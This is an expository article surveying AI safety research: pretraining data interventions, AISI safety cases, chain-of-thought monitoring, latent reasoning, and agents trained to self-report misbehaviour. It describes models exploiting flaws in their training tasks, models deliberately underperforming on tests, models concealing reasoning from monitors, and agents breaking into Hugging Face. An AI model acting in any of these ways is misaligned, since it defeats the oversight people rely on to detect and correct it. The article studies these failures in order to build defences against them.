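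The full recipe, which also included tags, reached 8.4%. Maini and colleagues scattered a warning marker through harmful passages and left safe text unmarked. During generation, a search procedure drops the continuations after which the model assigns the warning the highest probability. Like starting generation after a "good" marker, this relies on a learned association between a marker and a kind of text. When they introduced the tags only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. The gap appears to support using tags from the start of pretraining, though some of it may come from the added text, because the tagged pretraining run has the same rate as the full recipe.

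Filtering has a clearer use when the aim is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which Korbak co-authored, reported that filtering pretraining data makes safeguards in openly released models harder to remove. A model that was never trained on text about a dangerous technique cannot easily recall it, no matter how someone changes the model's behaviour. Filtering does not teach the model how to act when a user supplies the harmful material.

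Dearnaley drew a much larger conclusion from the work by Korbak and Maini. In *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, he argued that it reduces inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goal its designers chose, to the familiar task of curating a dataset. Like Korbak and colleagues, he reasoned that a model trained to imitate text is not rewarded for exploiting errors in its ratings. This is a fair point, but the experiments measured rude sentences, leaked details and compliance with harmful requests. They did not test whether a capable agent keeps its goals in situations unlike its training data, a problem that Dearnaley acknowledges in a footnote has no complete solution.

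Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to that question by studying what models learn from text about AI. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked whether an AI assistant would choose the aligned or the misaligned option. They had written no matching training documents for some of these questions.

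| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped here, unlike in the test by Maini and colleagues, but adding good examples helped much more. The improvement on questions without matching documents suggests that the model had learned more than a set of answers. The advantage persisted after post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. It also scored two to four percentage points lower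 on general ability tests. Choosing between two written options is still very different from acting. The added documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

### How early is early enough?

Tice and colleagues found that adding the good examples only in the last tenth of training before post-training gave most of the benefit, whereas the fresh start hypothesis implies that starting late should work much less well. Even when they added the examples only in the last 1%, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the examples were included throughout. The late version used about a tenth as much synthetic text. These models had already read hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary web text, including its accounts of dangerous AI, and a small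 amount of new text was enough to change their choices.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the methods of *Safety Pretraining* to models with 1.7 billion parameters at the beginning of training, after 20% or after 60% of 600 billion tokens. The best time depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% generally produced the most robust models. With the search procedure that avoids the warning marker, starting at the beginning was usually best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant. An exception was a test with automatically optimised attack strings, where the later starts did better even with the search.

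This tests the fresh start hypothesis only indirectly. Before the interventions began, the models trained only on safe text, so those with late interventions had little bad behaviour to unlearn. Models with early interventions also trained on more of the safety material, although more of it did not consistently make a model safer.

In August 2026, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues published a better-controlled comparison, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short first-person reflections into about a tenth of their training documents. In each reflection, an imagined assistant comments on the preceding text in light of a written set of values. One 3-billion-parameter model trained on these reflections from the start of pretraining, and another trained on the same ones only in the last stage. Both trained on the same set of tokens over the whole run, so the amount of data could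 not explain any difference between them.

On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections, the early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often. In a smaller pair of models, with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, the gap was only about 4 points, which suggests that small experiments may understate the value of starting early. However, a late start worked at least as well for helping the model resist attempts to make it carry out harmful requests.

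Timing therefore seems to matter more for some behaviours than for others. Late training may be enough when the added text closely resembles the situations the model will face, as in the scenarios of Tice and colleagues, while broader values may take longer to form. That would reconcile the two results, but nobody has tested it with the same models and questions. The results of Minder and colleagues also don't show that forgetting is the obstacle. Both of their models were trained on the harmful documents, and the reflections added another perspective without erasing what the models had learned from those documents.

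The early advantage on the dilemmas also appeared only when the post-training conversations matched the style and values of the reflections. Further fine-tuning on chemistry weakened the values of every model, though the models trained on the reflections early kept their lead. Compliance with a set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in safety examples equal to 5% of the chemistry data brought that rate back to about 2%, whether the model had been trained on the reflections early, late or not at all.

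## Safety cases and readable reasoning, 2024 to 2026

Conditional training and its successors aimed to produce a well-behaved model, but they did not give developers a way to show, before release, that a particular model was safe enough to use. Korbak worked on this problem at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

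According to *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, a safety case has three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links the two. The argument is needed because a test result alone does not show that a model is safe. Someone has to explain what the test measures and why passing it is enough. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and aviation, carmaking and healthcare have since adopted it.

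The simplest case for an AI system is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies this to cybersecurity. The main claim is that releasing the model will not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. In simplified form, the case rests on three sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
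|---|---|---|
| These are the easiest ways in which the model could add to the risk | A list of possible attackers, methods and targets | The list omits an easier one |
| A model that could do any of these things would also pass certain test tasks | Expert judgment or experiments with people | The tasks differ too much from real attacks |
| The model fails the tasks | Test results, with checks that the testers brought out its full ability | The model underperforms on purpose |

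AISI considers this a good argument for models with low enough capabilities. As a model's scores approach the danger threshold, the weaknesses in the last column matter more, and the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards prevent harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that developers can no longer soundly base a safety case for the strongest agents on inability, at least in cybersecurity.

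### Why the Institute chose this form

When AISI announced its safety-case work in 2024, it thought capability tests were enough for existing models, which could not cause disasters such as an irreversible loss of human control. It expected that later models would need other kinds of evidence and that developers would use different safety methods. A safety case lets each developer make an argument suited to its system. It also makes disagreements easier to locate, because critics can point to the sub-claim they think is wrong.

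AISI acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more advanced systems. It planned to write "sketches" instead, guessing at the evidence a future developer might have, to find out which research was missing. Korbak co-wrote one such sketch, published in January 2025, and other papers on AI control. This field studies how to safely use a model that may be working against the people in charge of it.

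Geoffrey Irving, AISI's research director and later its chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that the Institute started a Safety Case Team soon after he arrived in 2024 and later split it into several teams because different risks called for different work. Developers already had safeguards against people misusing models for biological attacks, so AISI could focus on trying to break them. For loss of control, experts disagreed about whether the threat was plausible, and at first no developer had defences to test. Safety cases became one of several tools the Institute used. *Our Research Agenda*, also from AISI, describes using safety case sketches to find gaps in control measures, alongside risk analysis methods borrowed from the nuclear and aviation industries.

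### When passing tests is not enough

Korbak's first post from this period, *Automation collapse* (October 2024), considers a plan to have AI systems do much of AI safety research. It distinguishes three versions. In the first, people design the safety method and AI systems fill in the details. In the second, an AI system designs the method, and people judge the method only by testing the models it produces. In the third, people also study the method itself and the AI system's justification for it.

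Korbak and his co-authors argued that the second version, which appears to save the most human effort, saves much less than it seems to. Suppose an AI researcher invents a training method, and the resulting model passes every test. People can trust that result only if they have good reason to think the tests would have caught an unsafe model. They therefore need a safety case for the whole arrangement of AI researcher, training environment and tests, just as they would for a method they had written themselves. In this sense the second version "collapses" into the first. Familiar problems also arise, since a model may detect flaws in an argument that people cannot find, or exploit mistakes that people make consistently.

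The post does not oppose automation, which could make research much faster. It advises writing the safety case before the automated research begins and considering whether a more restricted setup would be enough. A restricted setup would be easier to analyse and secure, and might work with a weaker model that is less likely to be misaligned. A reader asked what "less automation" meant, and the reply was that it mainly meant limiting the actions available to the AI researcher, though this might not always be possible.

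Another reader restated the argument more simply. Evidence about any process comes either from examining its design or from observing its results, and in the second case someone still has to explain why those results show that the process is safe. A third reader asked why the version in which people check the AI system's reasoning would not fail too. The challenge is fair because people who approve an argument need reason to believe they would have noticed a mistake in it. The post warns that such checking may be hard. In 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues went further in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, arguing that automated research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if no AI system was trying to sabotage it. They pointed out that much alignment research consists of vaguely defined tasks that are hard to supervise.

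*Eliciting bad contexts* (January 2025), by Irving, Joseph Bloom and Korbak, examines a more specific weakness of testing. A model may behave well in one situation while in some sense "knowing" of a related one in which it would behave badly. The three wanted a method that starts from the first situation and finds the second. They could easily confirm a success by running the model on the new input and looking at the output. This makes the problem potentially easier than finding out everything a model knows, where there may be no way to check the answer. They expected a reliable method to need access to the model's internal workings, and said no existing approach could do it yet.

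One commenter objected that, with enough effort, an attacker can find an input that makes almost any model say almost anything. If so, every model has bad contexts, and finding one reveals little about what the model is inclined to do. The reply was that this is a problem, but that a model someone has tricked still differs meaningfully from one that would go wrong on ordinary inputs. Nobody in the discussion could fully define that difference. Another commenter suggested searching only among plausible inputs, which would exclude many artificial tricks, though probably not all. Without a definition, a developer who found a bad context would not know whether it counted against the claim that the model has acceptable goals.

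### Critics of safety cases

Researchers in safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases, complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name without much of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument. AI safety cases, by contrast, tend to start with a finished model and infer that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template for supporting one of its claims with evidence but no argument connecting the two. They add that the record of other industries is no longer a reason to use safety cases for AI if developers leave out the practices those industries rely on.

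AISI had anticipated some of this. It described its template as only part of a safety case and said a full one would also cover staff training and the company's safety culture. Buhl and colleagues suggested that a developer could update its case throughout development. These remarks are brief, though, and Feakins and colleagues found little detailed work on decisions made before a model is finished.

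*Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* collects researchers' opinions. In it, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises a different worry, that asking people to argue that a model is safe could bias their judgment. He also doubts that companies would slow down if they could not make a convincing case, and would prefer them to report the risks they find. Joshua Clymer, an early proponent of safety cases for AI, says that thinking about them improved his understanding of the risks, for example by drawing his attention to faults that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. If a fault occurs once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of missing it, but a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations will show it about 100 times. Yet Clymer, too, favours risk reports as a near-term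 policy, because they take less work and face less political resistance.

Several proposals address the danger of bias. Buhl and colleagues recommend that a red team, a group whose job is to find flaws, should be able to reject a safety case before it reaches the people deciding on release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies an established assurance method to AISI's cyber template and examines how much confidence such a case deserves. These steps could make a bad argument easier to spot. They do not resolve Greenblatt's point about companies, because a developer that cannot make its case may release the model anyway unless a law or a binding commitment prevents it.

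### Why hard tasks may require written reasoning

A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts, could provide evidence that behavioural tests miss. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues urged developers to study and preserve this source of evidence. The co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper.

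Their argument starts from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. If a model has 100 layers and each step of its reasoning takes one layer, it must write a token before it can begin the 101st step. For a long enough chain of dependent steps, the model therefore has to use its text as working memory.

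This does not guarantee that people can understand the text, but Korbak and colleagues expect it to be readable by default because pretraining teaches models to use words much as people do. The incriminating part of the reasoning may also be missing, since a model might write out the harmless steps and do the others internally. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

Models often write out their reasoning even when a task does not require it. Some models that exploited flaws in their training tasks wrote phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor, usually another language model, can flag such passages so that the developer can block or examine the action. But later training could remove the habit of writing out reasoning, so monitoring offers weaker protection on tasks that do not require it.

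Korbak and colleagues identified several developments that could make reasoning less readable:

- Heavier use of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could cause the text to drift away from ordinary English. They cite Korbak's own work from 2022 as evidence that this can happen.
- Training the reasoning itself to be shorter, or to contain nothing offensive, could make it a less accurate record of how the model reaches its decisions.
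- Training final answers to please people could have a similar effect indirectly, because the same parameters produce both the answers and the reasoning.
- New designs could let models reason at length in internal numbers, without writing anything.

They asked developers to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They accepted that supervising the reasoning could be worthwhile if it made a model much safer and only slightly less monitorable. They made no recommendation on showing the reasoning to users, since public embarrassment might push companies to train it to look innocent.

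A more basic objection is that a model may settle on an answer for one reason and then write down a more presentable one. Korbak and colleagues accepted that chains of thought are incomplete, and cited several studies showing this. They replied that a monitor can still catch some misbehaviour, which makes it useful as an additional layer of protection. They also warned that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when a task does not require the model to think in writing. Their reply answers the objection for a developer who wants to catch more misbehaviour. A safety case would also have to show that the absence of suspicious text is evidence of safety, which depends on how much a model can do without writing.

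### What models can work out silently

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with questions that require combining two facts. A typical question was where Russ's spouse was born. To answer it, a model had to combine the facts that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Because these facts were invented, the model could not have memorised the answer during pretraining. They released a first version of the paper in November 2024 and summarised the results online in September 2025.

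The researchers created 693 such pairs of facts and fine-tuned four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 pairs, the training data also contained the combined question and its answer, so the models could learn to put two facts together. For the other 243, the training data contained only the separate facts, and the researchers tested the models on the combined questions. The models did well when they could reason in writing, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, although they recalled the individual facts almost perfectly.

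One possible explanation was that a model stored the second fact in an earlier layer than the first and so could not look them up in order. If that were the only problem, about half the pairs should have been in the right order by chance. The researchers trained Llama to store the first facts in its early layers and the second facts in later ones, but accuracy did not improve. Rewarding the model for internally representing the connecting person, Hay in the example, did not help either.

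Two changes did produce correct answers without written reasoning. The first was to put both facts in the same training document or in the prompt. A reader pointed out in the discussion of the online post *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that a model trained on such documents might only associate the names in them, and the person who replied conceded that this probably does not count as true reasoning. The second change was to combine an invented fact with a real one, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language and the year that language was released. Across 17 sets of facts, Llama recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly. A model that always combined the facts it knew would have answered about 65%.

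So even a small model can reason without writing out its steps, but not reliably. The researchers had no good explanation for why one real fact made such a difference. They advised against drawing conclusions about agents from trivia questions and recommended testing directly whether monitors catch misbehaving agents.

Later models are much better at multi-step reasoning without writing it out. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt tested models on questions that combined real facts in ways unlikely to appear in the training data. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% and 34% when the prompt included meaningless extra text, and 46% and 18% without it. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning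 directly, so he counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong, though he thought there was a small chance that some reasoning went unreported. Planning a complex action takes many more steps than these questions, but the trend suggests that developers will have to keep measuring which tasks are hard enough to require written reasoning.

### Self-reports and control over reasoning

Korbak mentored researchers at MATS in a joint programme with two OpenAI colleagues, Micah Carroll and Miles Wang. MATS's *OpenAI Control & Oversight* lists four example projects: making agents put more of their thinking into words, training them to be more honest, making their chains of thought easier to monitor, and building monitors that can look up more information and question the agent.

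*Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* (February 2026), a paper from his mentorship, addresses the possibility that alignment training will fail. Lee, Chen and Korbak trained agents based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 to call a reporting tool whenever they behaved deceptively. In situations unlike those in training, this significantly reduced how often agents caused undetected harm, and it worked better than monitors of similar ability. As in conditional training, the model learns to associate bad behaviour with a marker, but here it produces the marker itself as a warning. The result is promising because a model has access to information about its own behaviour that an outside monitor may lack. Its value for more capable agents depends on whether they would keep reporting when they had a strong reason not to.

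In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and two other OpenAI researchers addressed a related worry about monitoring, that a model that could control its written reasoning might also be able to hide its intentions. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes how they gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write it entirely in lowercase. The leading models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote that they were failing, then continued to fail. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one small open model, control fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them made them follow the instructions only slightly more often.

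These findings are reassuring about the models of early 2026, but a model that is poor at following style instructions might still be better at concealing a plan, particularly if training had rewarded concealment. The researchers acknowledged this limit and said they did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

OpenAI committed to reporting these scores alongside monitorability results in its system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and restated its commitment not to train the reasoning of its leading models directly. These commitments are close to what the 2025 position paper asked of developers. Irving says that OpenAI and Anthropic also now use monitors on their own systems, and that no developer had such defences when AISI began its research on control.
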